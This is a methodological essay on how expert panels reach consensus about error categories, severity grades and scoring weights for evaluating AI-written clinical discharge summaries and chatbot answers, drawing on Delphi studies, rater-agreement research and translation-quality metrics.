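In the second round of the chatbot index, W was between 0.13 and 0.17 for the three kinds of rating. All three values were statistically significant (*p* ≤ 0.001), which the team wrongly took as a sign of a high level of agreement. A significant result means only that the rankings are unlikely to be entirely unrelated, not that they are similar.

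The average correlation between two panellists' rankings is (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1). For 15 panellists and these values of W, it is between 0.07 and 0.11, so one expert's ranking of the indicators is almost no help in predicting another's. Random rankings by 15 people would give a W of about 0.07 on average. With 15 people and 37 items, a W above roughly 0.09 is significant at the 5% level, because the test can detect a very weak pattern when the list is long.

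The low values are compatible with agreement about what to include. In the second round every indicator had a mean above 4 on all three scales, so there was little difference between items for the experts to agree on. They considered all the indicators important but had no common view of which were most important.

W is therefore the wrong measure for a vote on which categories to include. It would suit a panel that has to rank categories, for example because reviewers only have time to check for five. In that case the steering group should report W itself and treat the *p*-value as secondary.

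### How much depends on who was asked

Whichever rule the steering group chooses, it applies that rule to the votes of a small panel representing a larger group of experts. The table shows how often a category would pass if the steering group could draw 20 panellists at random from all eligible experts, depending on the share of eligible experts who favour the category.

| Support among all eligible experts | Passes at 75% (15 votes) | Passes at 80% (16 votes) |
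|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 5% |
| 70% | 42% | 24% |
| 75% | 62% | 41% |
| 80% | 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% |

If 75% of experts favour a category, a panel of 20 has a probability of about 0.62 of accepting it at a 75% threshold and 0.41 at an 80% threshold, although the thresholds differ by only one vote. Two such panels voting separately at the 75% threshold would reach opposite decisions on this category 47% of the time. This is one reason the gap between the two panels in the RNA study is not surprising.

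A larger panel makes the result more reliable for categories whose support is well above or below the threshold, but not for those at the threshold. With 40 panellists, a category that 75% of experts support would pass a 75% threshold only 58% of the time. Real panels aren't random samples, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than these figures indicate.

A steering group can publish the number of votes for each category along with the verdict, so that readers can judge how precise the agreement figure is. For 15 votes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%, so the difference between 75% and 80% agreement means little.

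A panel can also use two thresholds, with a middle band like the one in the GAMER rule. With 20 panellists, it might accept a category at 16 votes or more, drop it at 10 or fewer, and revise the rest for another vote. If 75% of experts favour a category, a single 80% threshold would eliminate it 59% of the time, whereas the first vote with a middle band would do so only about 1% of the time.

For an error taxonomy, it makes sense to lean towards keeping doubtful categories. Reviewers will discover a useless category when they try it on real summaries, and the steering group can then merge it with another. But if the panel drops a category it needed, the errors end up under "other" or nobody counts them.

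### A framework decided by single votes

The IMPACT framework shows how much can depend on one person. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide a standard way to judge AI advice in intensive care. The framework consists of quality criteria rather than error categories, grouped into six domains, such as precision and timeliness, each with several subitems.

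Fifty-eight people from 12 countries and regions reviewed the draft, 36 of them from Taiwan. Most were intensive care doctors, and the others included AI researchers, engineers, nurses and pharmacists. Forty-two then voted, 25 of them from Taiwan. They voted once, mostly by live poll during two online meetings, and could not see one another's answers. Yeh and colleagues say they held only one vote because they had already refined the items in earlier phases and had limited resources for international coordination.

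The voters judged whether each item was necessary (for the CVR) and how relevant it was (for the I-CVI). At least 70% of the panel had to vote an item necessary, and its I-CVI had to be at least 0.80. Blank answers counted as votes against.

All six domains passed, and so did 21 of the 24 subitems. The three that failed did so narrowly:

| Subitem | "Necessary" votes out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
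| Next-step planning | 29 | 69.0% |
| Mechanistic understanding | 28 | 66.7% |
| Alternative options | 27 | 64.3% |

Next-step planning fell one vote short of the agreement threshold. Blanks counted against an item, so one person skipping the question could have changed the result. By Ayre and Scally's method, 27 votes out of 42 are more than chance would explain, so a team that used the statistical minimum would have kept all 24 subitems.

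Yeh and colleagues also justify each removal by saying that the subitem overlapped with one they kept. For example, next-step planning overlapped with timing and intervals. That is plausible, but timing and intervals was among the three retained subitems with the least agreement, so a slightly different panel might have dropped it and kept next-step planning.

The cut-off for the CVR is given as both at least 0.429 and at least 0.40. A share of exactly 70% gives 0.40, while 0.429 is the rounded value for 30 votes, the smallest whole number that reaches 70% of the 42 panelists. The discrepancy did not affect the result, since 29 votes fall short of both cut-offs. In a panel of 40, however, an item with 28 votes would have a CVR of exactly 0.40, so it would pass the lower cut-off and fail the higher one.

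Eight of the 42 voters were members of the steering committee. Yeh and colleagues recounted the votes without them, which more organisers should do. On the CVR, the same 21 subitems passed and the same three failed. On the I-CVI, two of the subitems they had kept fell to 0.79 (27 of 34 votes), each one vote short of their own limit of 0.80. Both stayed in the framework. They had met the limit only with the committee's votes, but this is a minor problem because they would have met the more common cut-off of 0.78 without them.

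After the vote, the panellists saw the totals and commented on the wording. The steering committee then made the final decisions about what to keep and how to phrase it, and nobody voted on the revised text. This may not matter much for the broad subitems. All 42 voters considered accuracy of content necessary, and probably would have under any wording.

### Fixing the rule before the vote

If a steering group fixes its agreement rule before it sees any votes, it can't choose one to suit the outcome. When 15 of 20 votes favour including "omitted follow-up finding", a group that likes the category can cite 75% agreement, a median of 4 or a content validity ratio (CVR) of 0.50. A group that dislikes it can cite the mean, the interquartile range or an 80% threshold. Each of these rules has precedents in published studies. The choice can distort the result even if everyone is honest, because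 people who have worked on a draft for months will easily convince themselves that the rule that preserves it is the most reasonable.

Many published studies don't let readers check whether the organisers defined consensus in advance. Of the 287 studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review, 36% reported defining it in advance, 3% reported defining it afterwards, and 61% did not report when. Other reviews have found higher shares, up to 89%.

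A statement in the final paper is also weak evidence that the threshold was set in advance. Yeh and colleagues describe their cut-offs as predefined but did not register a protocol, so readers cannot check the claim. Luo and colleagues registered theirs with the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research. The article that sets out their rule appeared in August 2025, more than a year after the panel had finished voting, so only the earlier registration can show what they had planned. A dated document posted in a public repository before the first questionnaire goes out would prove that the threshold was set in advance.

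There is little reason to show panellists the threshold alongside the results between rounds. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which panellists were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. When agreement was below the consensus level, some seemed to vote against the majority on purpose. The researchers suspected that revealing the consensus had led some experts to manipulate the result. This explanation is speculative, but omitting the threshold has no drawback.

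The rule should cover more than a percentage. For the panel of 30 hospital doctors, family doctors and pharmacists, the steering group might write:

- **Inclusion.** Accept a category if at least 24 panellists want reviewers to count it as an error. Drop it if 15 or fewer do. Otherwise revise it and ask again.
- **Meaning.** Accept a definition only if at least 24 panellists give the same answer, yes or no, for every sample passage.
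- **Denominator.** "Can't tell" counts as a vote, and it is neither a yes nor a no. If someone drops out, the thresholds become 80% and 50% of those who remain, rounded up for acceptance and down for rejection.
- **Voters.** Members of the steering group do not vote.

The condition on meaning matters most. In the three-round example, the category "Unsupported addition" would have met the condition on inclusion in the first round, but only one of its five sample passages reached 24 matching answers. Three of the five did in the second round, and all six, including a new one, did in the third. Under this rule, the category passes in the third round instead of the first, with a definition that most panellists apply in the same way.

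The threshold of 24 is a judgement, as is the 80% that others use. It also doesn't show divisions within a profession. The five family doctors who still objected to the passage about another X-ray are half of the family doctors on the panel. If the steering group also wants a majority within each profession, it has to put that in the rule before the first vote.

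## Handling disagreement that remains

Panels often finish with items they have neither accepted nor rejected. *COHESION*, a project that chose which outcomes to measure in studies of a brain disorder in newborns, ended its Delphi surveys with 48 outcomes accepted and 38 undecided. An error taxonomy can't leave that many categories open, because reviewers need to know what to mark. The steering group has to find out why the panel is divided on a category before deciding what to do with it. A vote of 15 to 15 can come from a bad definition, or from a disagreement that a better definition won't resolve.

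### Why a category divides the panel

In this invented example, two error categories for discharge summaries still lack consensus after the third round. "Unexplained drug change" covers summaries that report a new or stopped drug without giving the reason. "Lost uncertainty" covers summaries that turn a tentative conclusion into a firm one, such as by changing "probable pneumonia" in the record to "pneumonia". The steering group asks its 30 panellists to rate each category from 1 (never count this as an error) to 9 (always count it).

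| Category | Rated 1–3 | Rated 4–6 | Rated 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained drug change | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Lost uncertainty | 14 | 2 | 14 |

Both categories average about 5. The ratings for the first are spread across the scale, as one would expect if people find the question vague or think the answer depends on the case. The second has two clusters of people who have made up their minds. The clusters don't show what separates them, though, so the steering group has to check the possible causes one at a time:

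1. Compare how panellists label sample passages. If the labels differ, the wording is at fault.
2. Ask each panellist who they imagined reading the summary, and for what purpose. Then name the reader and ask for a new rating.
3. Ask what panellists have seen go wrong in practice, circulate the cases without names, and ask again.
4. Treat what is left as a difference in professional values. As a check, ask each side to write down the other side's argument in a form that the other side accepts.

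Values come last because blaming them is tempting. A steering group that puts a split down to values doesn't have to fix its definition.

For "lost uncertainty", the panellists label the passages alike, so the wording is clear. Three opponents change their minds when they learn that the reader is a family doctor who can't open the hospital record. Two more do so after reading about a patient with "probable pneumonia" that was actually cancer, whose doctor stopped looking because the word "probable" had been dropped. The nine who still object think a summary should commit to a working diagnosis, because a page full of hedges hides what the family doctor has to do. The supporters think the family doctor should always know how sure the hospital was.

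| Cause | Typical votes | Typical comment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Wide spread, and mixed labels on the passages | "Does this include a change of dose?" | Reword, or split the category if it covers two mistakes |
| Different assumed tasks | Two clusters that match the reader people had in mind | "Fine for a specialist, useless for a patient" | Narrow the category to one kind of reader or document |
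| Different experience | Clusters that follow the workplace and shift when people see cases | "I have never known this to matter" | Share cases and vote again, or keep the category as optional for the settings where it matters |
| Different values | Two clusters that stay put, with the passages labelled alike | "A summary should commit itself" | Publish the category as contested, with both positions |

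Dropping a category makes sense if few panellists want it and another category covers their concern, or if panellists still label the passages differently after several rewrites.

These signs are only rules of thumb. A gap between professions, for example, may come from how people use the scale. *The COMET Handbook* reports that patients are more likely than health professionals to rate an outcome as essential, which could mean that patients care more about the outcomes or that they give higher scores in general.

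### Persuasion and conformity

When panellists see new information and vote again, their votes may converge because they have learned something (informational influence) or because they don't want to stand apart from the group (normative influence). Anonymity hides who disagrees with whom, but a panellist who reads that 80% of the group voted the other way still feels some pressure. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that both kinds of influence remain in a Delphi process. They also warn that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise.

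In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) describe their 1996 experiment, which tested the effects of averages and reasons separately. Before answering again, some forecasters got no feedback, some saw the group's averages, and some saw only other people's reasons. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer, and their accuracy improved the most. The others made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their accuracy. Rowe and Wright also cite a 1974 study by Best in which averages with reasons led to more accurate judgements than averages alone.

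Showing people the reasons behind other answers doesn't always make their own more accurate. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), 252 people recruited online made ten yes-or-no forecasts. After each forecast, they saw between 6 and 18 earlier answers with reasons, two-thirds of which disagreed with their own. They changed just over one answer in ten, and the changes for the worse roughly cancelled out the changes for the better. Every participant saw reasons, so the experiment can't show whether percentages alone would have changed more people's answers. The participants also weren't experts, and a well-argued forecast can still turn out wrong.

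Showing panellists only percentages, without reasons, seems to push votes away from the middle. In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) analysed five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health professionals judged which aspects of life and functioning are relevant in schizophrenia. In the final round, panellists saw their own earlier answer and the percentage who had called each item relevant, but no reasons. They kept 89% of their answers, but support usually rose further for items at 75% or more and fell for items below that.

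This is probably the study that Schifano and Niederberger call an experiment when they describe the 75% effect, although nobody assigned panellists to different kinds of feedback. The organisers had also asked for a short list, so panellists who saw 65% support for an item may have given up on it because it seemed unlikely to make the list. Even so, the pattern should worry anyone using a threshold of about 75%. On a panel of 30, categories with 23 and 22 votes have 77% and 73% support. Feedback could widen that one-vote difference until the panel seems to have clearly accepted one category and rejected the other.

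Other details of the feedback have had mixed effects. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2015), in *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys*, randomly assigned patients and health professionals to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings separately. Which feedback people saw made no difference to how often or how far they changed their ratings. Meijering and Tobi (2018), in *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, tested the effect of showing panellists their own earlier ratings. According to Barrios and colleagues, panellists who saw their earlier ratings changed their opinions less.

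A change of vote after seeing other people's scores isn't always conformity. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* (2020) reports that panellists' important reasons for changing scores included having had time to reflect and being prompted by the other scores to consider an item from someone else's point of view. However, people may be reluctant to admit that they conformed.

When a category still divides the panel, it seems best to send panellists the arguments from both sides without the vote percentages, and to ask anyone who changes their vote which argument persuaded them. The evidence for this is limited and comes mostly from forecasting. Rowe and Wright advise against further rounds when panellists have fundamental grounds for their positions.

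### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* that some expert disagreement can't be removed. They wrote prompts in the style of people with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered 90 prompts each. Three psychiatrists then rated all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight quality criteria, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The psychiatrists had a written description of every score and had spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences.

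The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each criterion, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 count as poor.

| Criterion | ICC | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
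| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was widest on suicide and self-harm, and their data broadly support this. The six most disputed answers in the study all concerned suicide or self-harm. Ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts differed from the three psychiatrists' average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD, though their table puts answers about hallucinations marginally higher, at 0.602.

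In interviews afterwards, psychiatrist A reported first asking whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the answer would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might end the conversation. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI can't see. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three held coherent but incompatible views of good care. They think more training would not help, because agreement would require someone to give up a defensible position. They also think an average of the ratings represents nobody's judgement.

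The criterion on boundaries is the best evidence for this. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Of the 170 answers that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. C gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The raters' disagreement is real, but the rubric made it look larger. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". An answer that recommends seeing a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. Rater A can give it a 4 and rater C a 2, and the rubric supports both scores. The average is 3, which the rubric reserves for a partial disclaimer with slightly bossy advice, and that description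 doesn't match the answer they rated.

A better form would ask separately whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional care, and whether it makes a diagnosis. A and C would probably agree on nearly all of these questions. They would still disagree about whether a missing disclaimer counts as an error, but a panel can vote on that.

The harm ratings pose a more serious problem for the paper's interpretation. Jafari and colleagues take higher scores to mean more harm, and conclude that C found the answers both more dangerous and less adequate than the other two raters did. In the published rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C actually rated the answers as safer than the others did. C could coherently have judged the answers harmless but inadequate, though the paper describes a different view.

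The harm scores also bunch near the top of the scale. When most answers are about equally safe, the ICC will be low even if raters differ by only a point, because the answers themselves vary so little. The low ICCs for harm are therefore weaker evidence of clashing philosophies than the paper suggests.

The study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so their disagreements could reflect either schools of thought or personal habits. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so we don't know how consistent each one was. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found principles for choices they had made more loosely.

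Jafari and colleagues write that a larger pool of raters would not resolve the disagreement. It would, however, make the average more stable. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For boundaries, this gives 0.22 with three psychiatrists and 0.74 with thirty. The average would still combine two different standards, so the objection to averaging still applies. But thirty raters would show whether psychiatrists really fall into distinct groups.

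The study provides good evidence that A and C disagreed about what an AI must disclose. For the other criteria, its data can't show whether disagreement came from different values, vague scales or personal strictness.

### Clinicians who agreed about suicide risk

Another group of clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk and agreed far more often. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested the rubric behind VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots. Language models simulated users at different levels of risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Three clinicians from a rotating group of six rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human care.

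All three clinicians gave the same rating in 74.7% of the 450 cases, and two of the three agreed in nearly all the rest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for the clinicians and 0.147 overall for the psychiatrists.

| | Three-psychiatrist study | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ten kinds of risk, from suicide to ADHD | Suicide risk |
| Text | One answer to one message | Conversations of up to 20 turns |
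| Ratings | Eight criteria, scored 1 to 5 | Five criteria, rated best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant |
| Form | A description of each score | 30 specific items that determine the ratings |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after each batch of 30 conversations |
| Raters | Chosen for their different backgrounds | All from one company |

The topic can't explain the contrast, since suicide was among the psychiatrists' worst areas for agreement. The form is a more likely reason. The VERA-MH rubric rates a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI as "suboptimal", with low potential for harm, which settles in advance the question that divided A and C. The clinicians only had to notice whether the disclosure was there, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have chosen the same rule. GPT-4o, using the same form, also matched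 the clinicians' majority ratings closely (0.81), which suggests that the form determines much of the rating.

The choice of raters probably raised agreement as well. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. Bentley and colleagues, who also work for the company and hold equity in it, acknowledge that a shared culture may have inflated agreement. The 0.77 figure also pools all five criteria, and agreement varied between them.

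Of the 229 remaining disagreements between two clinicians, 27.5% were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the most common pairing. The worst item on the form determines the overall rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale. An error taxonomy avoids this by recording each error separately.

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap in agreement. A direct test would be to have both groups of raters use both forms. If A and C agreed when they used the VERA-MH form, the rubric would explain most of the gap. If they still disagreed, the paper's argument about clinical philosophies would look much stronger.

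### One list or a record of dissent

The practical argument for forcing a single list is that the counts otherwise depend on who did the reviewing, as they did for the pharmacist and the family doctor who read Mrs A's summary. The VERA-MH clinicians also show that people can apply a shared rule consistently even if they would not have written it themselves.

But a single list can hide a choice that matters. Suppose reviewers find these errors in the same number of summaries from two systems:

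| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in agreed categories | 40 | 36 |
| "Lost uncertainty" | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 51 |

System 2 is better if "lost uncertainty" doesn't count as an error and worse if it does. A hospital that sees only one total won't know that its choice of system depends on a question that split the panel. If it also saw the panel's arguments, it could decide which side's view suits its own doctors.

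Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical framework before they start, and that researchers keep the ratings for each framework separate. This preserves more information, but it needs several raters per framework and would give an error taxonomy a different count for each one. For most taxonomies, it should be enough to have every reviewer mark the contested categories by the same definition and to report those counts on a separate line, because reviewers can agree that a feature is present without agreeing that it is an error.

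The taxonomy should then include a minority report for each contested category. Members of each side should write their own paragraph, because a steering group that favours the category may unintentionally weaken the objections. For "lost uncertainty", the report might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | The record marks a conclusion as tentative, and the summary presents it as certain. |
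| Final vote | 19 for, 9 against, 2 undecided (24 needed). Six of the opponents are hospital doctors and three are pharmacists. |
| For | The family doctor needs to know how sure the hospital was, because a firm diagnosis discourages further tests. |
| Against | A summary should commit to a working diagnosis. Hedges make it longer and hide what needs doing. |
| What could change the vote | A trial of whether family doctors miss more wrong diagnoses when summaries leave out the uncertainty |

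The last row matters because a dispute over values often includes a factual claim. If it turned out that hedges don't hide anything from family doctors, some of the nine opponents might change their minds.

Contested categories should be rare. Each one can be counted or left out, so ten of them would allow 1,024 ways to calculate the error total, and a company could advertise whichever made its system look best. The steering group can limit this by reserving the "contested" label for disputes that remain after all four checks, and by requiring users of the taxonomy to report two totals, one with all the contested categories and one with none.

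## Agreeing on how serious each error is

Reviewers grade severity separately from category because errors in the same category can differ in seriousness. An omitted follow-up finding, for example, can be a lung nodule or a slightly raised cholesterol level. The severity guidelines from Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, allow even a punctuation error to count as critical, and a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose would qualify.

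Panellists also need to vote separately on whether something is an error and how serious it is. For example, a family doctor may think she can usually guess why a hospital stopped a drug. If the questionnaire asks only whether "unexplained drug change" is an error, she may vote no because she thinks it rarely matters. If it also asks about severity, she can accept the category and grade most cases as minor. The steering group can then tell whether panellists reject a category or just consider it unimportant.

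### Three ways to grade

| Method | What the panel votes on | What it has to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| One grade per category | How serious each category is | Whether the grade describes the typical case or the worst one |
| A grade for each error | Definitions of the grades, with graded examples | Who reads the text, whether they would notice the error, and how unlikely a harm may be and still count |
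| A grid of likelihood against consequence | The levels on each side and the risk in each cell | Whether "likelihood" means the chance of the error or the chance of harm, and whether to count one patient or many |

Giving every error in a category the same grade is the easiest method to apply, because reviewers don't have to judge severity themselves. Grading each error individually is more accurate if reviewers can do it consistently. A grid that combines severity and frequency suits a hospital that has to decide which risks to deal with first, but it requires an estimate of how often each error happens, which a panel can't supply by voting.

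Whichever method it chooses, the panel should grade errors for the same reader it had in mind when it voted on the categories. That reader might be a family doctor who can't open the hospital record.

The panel also has to decide whether an error's grade should depend on how likely someone is to catch it. A pharmacist dispensing apixaban would probably query "once daily", since patients normally take it twice a day. Nobody would query the invented X-ray, because it looks ordinary. If the panel considers this, it would grade the wrong dose as less serious and the X-ray as more serious.

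The choice between grading the worst case and the typical case matters most for the omitted lung nodule. Most nodules turn out to be harmless, so a panel that grades the typical case might call the omission minor, even though a few nodules are early cancers. A panel that grades the worst case could call almost any error serious, because with enough bad luck it can lead to a death. A reasonable compromise is to grade the worst outcome that could follow without a second, unrelated mistake. This rule makes the omitted nodule serious without treating a misspelt street name as life-threatening.

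### A framework for clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded each error and then assessed the major ones on a grid. They worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes from consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts or workflows, mostly having GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, with 25 transcripts per experiment.

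Their taxonomy divides hallucinations by what went wrong and omissions by what is missing:

| Error | Type | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Fabrication | Information that is not in the transcript | 43% |
| | Negation | The note negates a clinically relevant fact | 30% |
| | Contextual | The note mixes unrelated topics | 17% |
| | Causality | The note guesses at a cause | 10% |
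| Omission | Current issues | Details of the present problem | 55% of major omissions |
| | Background | Past illnesses, drugs, allergies, family and social history | 35% |
| | Information and plan | Explanations and plans for treatment | 10% |

The company recruited and trained 50 doctors. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence in a note, and whether the note had left out anything relevant from each sentence in the transcript. They graded an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. This rule settles two of the questions above. "Could" suggests grading by the worst case, and "left uncorrected" means reviewers should assume that nobody notices the error.

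When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience decided the grade. Every error therefore has a final grade, but the disputed grades are one person's judgment and not a consensus. The article doesn't report how often the doctors disagreed.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
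| Graded major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital that worked only on hallucinations would leave most of the major errors in place. The two headline percentages can't be compared directly because one is a share of the sentences in the notes and the other is a share of the sentences in the transcripts.

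The percentages also combine results from good and bad prompts, and apparently from an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes, so they don't describe any single system. One workflow produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while another produced one major hallucination.

The team's grid has five levels of likelihood and five of consequence. Likelihood runs from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). Consequence runs from "minor" to "catastrophic" and depends partly on the number of patients affected. One death is "major" and several are "catastrophic", so "major" has a different meaning for consequences than for errors.

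The bigger problem is that 25 notes are too few to estimate how likely each error is. One faulty note is 4% of the sample, so an error is rated "very low" only if it never occurs. Even then, its true rate could be as high as 11% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), which is "medium" on the same scale.

Asgari and colleagues adopted the distinction between hallucinations and omissions from earlier AI research, based the grades on protocols for certifying medical devices, and proposed the subtypes themselves. They describe no Delphi process, vote or other formal consensus method. They call their study the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes to date, so a project can evidently label errors on a large scale without a panel. However, the study lacks evidence that clinicians outside the company would separate major from minor errors in the same way.

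Two physical therapists in Kyoto, Nakano and Imura (2026), later changed the definition of a major error. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, they applied the taxonomy to 11 AI-written summaries. They kept the error types but dropped the five levels of consequence, because they thought a rehabilitation summary was unlikely to lead directly to death or permanent disability. Instead, they graded an error major if it could cause problems in managing the patient, including at handover. They settled disagreements by discussion because they lacked the resources for a senior adjudicator. They graded 10 of 19 hallucinations (53%) major, but this figure can't be compared with the 44% in the earlier study because the definitions differed.

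Their results show that errors of the same type can differ in severity. Five of six fabrications and five of 12 contextual errors were major, while the only causality error was minor. Assigning one fixed grade to each type would have misgraded at least six of the 19 errors.

### Turning grades into a score

Developers often want a single number, so they give each grade a weight. The best-known scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for evaluating translations that dates from 2014. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give its current default weights:

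| Grade | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on whether readers can use, understand or rely on the text | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on any of these | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for use, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

The penalty is the sum, over all errors, of the severity weight times a weight for the error type, which is usually 1. In its simplest form, the score is

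Score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words)

Other organisations use different weights. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (Directorate-General for Translation, 2024) multiplies minor errors by 50, major ones by 150 and critical ones by 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. Suppose two systems write the same number of words about the same patients. System 1 makes one critical error, and System 2 makes five major and three minor ones.

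| Weights | System 1 | System 2 | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM (1, 5, 25) | 25 | 5 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 28 | System 1 |
| European Parliament (50, 150, 1,500) | 1,500 | 5 × 150 + 3 × 50 = 900 | System 2 |

Reviewers found the same errors and agreed on every grade, yet the ranking depends on the weights.

The choice of weights can also change how real systems rank. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, and gave most major errors a weight of 5. Among the English-to-German systems, eTranslation had a slightly better total than Tencent's system (2.33 penalty points per segment against 2.35), but it had more points for major errors (1.18 against 1.15) and fewer for minor ones. If major errors had counted five times as much, Tencent's system would have ranked higher. The two systems were nearly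 tied, though, and weights are unlikely to change the ranking when one system is clearly better.

No one appears to have derived these weights from evidence about harm. Freitag and colleagues fixed minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, compared four sets of weights and found that weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable rankings. The correlation between rankings was only 0.27, though, and weights that give stable rankings can still fail to reflect which errors hurt people.

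Evaluators also disagree about how many grades to use. Freitag and colleagues dropped "critical" because they expected the line between it and "major" to be highly subjective. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of translated memes, dropped it because its researchers found no meaningful distinction in fluent translations, while *LQM* (2026), a newer taxonomy for translation errors, keeps all three grades. The case for a critical grade is stronger in medicine, where a panel can tie it to outcomes such as death or lasting injury. If the panel is unsure, reviewers can record finer grades and merge them later. The system in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) records four levels of severity, then combines them into minor and major.

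The MQM formula divides the error penalty by text length, which is a bigger problem for discharge summaries than for translations. One critical error lowers the score by 50 points in a 50-word summary but by only 5 points in a 500-word summary, even though a missing nodule is equally dangerous in both. Counting errors per summary avoids this.

A text can also reach the pass mark despite a dangerous error. Lommel and colleagues give the example of a client who accepts 28 penalty points per 1,000 words for technical help written by users. A text with one critical error (25 points) would pass. Many organisations therefore fail any text with a critical error, whatever its score. For discharge summaries, it seems best to adopt that rule, publish the number of errors at each grade, and use a weighted total only as a supplement. A team that publishes a total should say whether another common set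 of weights would change the ranking.

### Weights from paired comparisons

Panels can also derive weights by comparing items two at a time. Thomas Saaty developed the usual method, the analytic hierarchy process, in the late 1970s. *Applying the Analytic Hierarchy Process in healthcare research* (Schmidt, Aumann and colleagues, 2015) reviews the method's slowly growing use in medicine.

For each pair, a panellist says which item matters more and by how much, from 1 (equal) to 9 (far more). Suppose she thinks an omitted follow-up finding matters twice as much as a wrong medication detail and six times as much as unnecessary content, and that a wrong medication detail matters three times as much as unnecessary content. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals:

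| | Omitted finding | Wrong medication | Unnecessary content | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted finding | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Wrong medication | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| Unnecessary content | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

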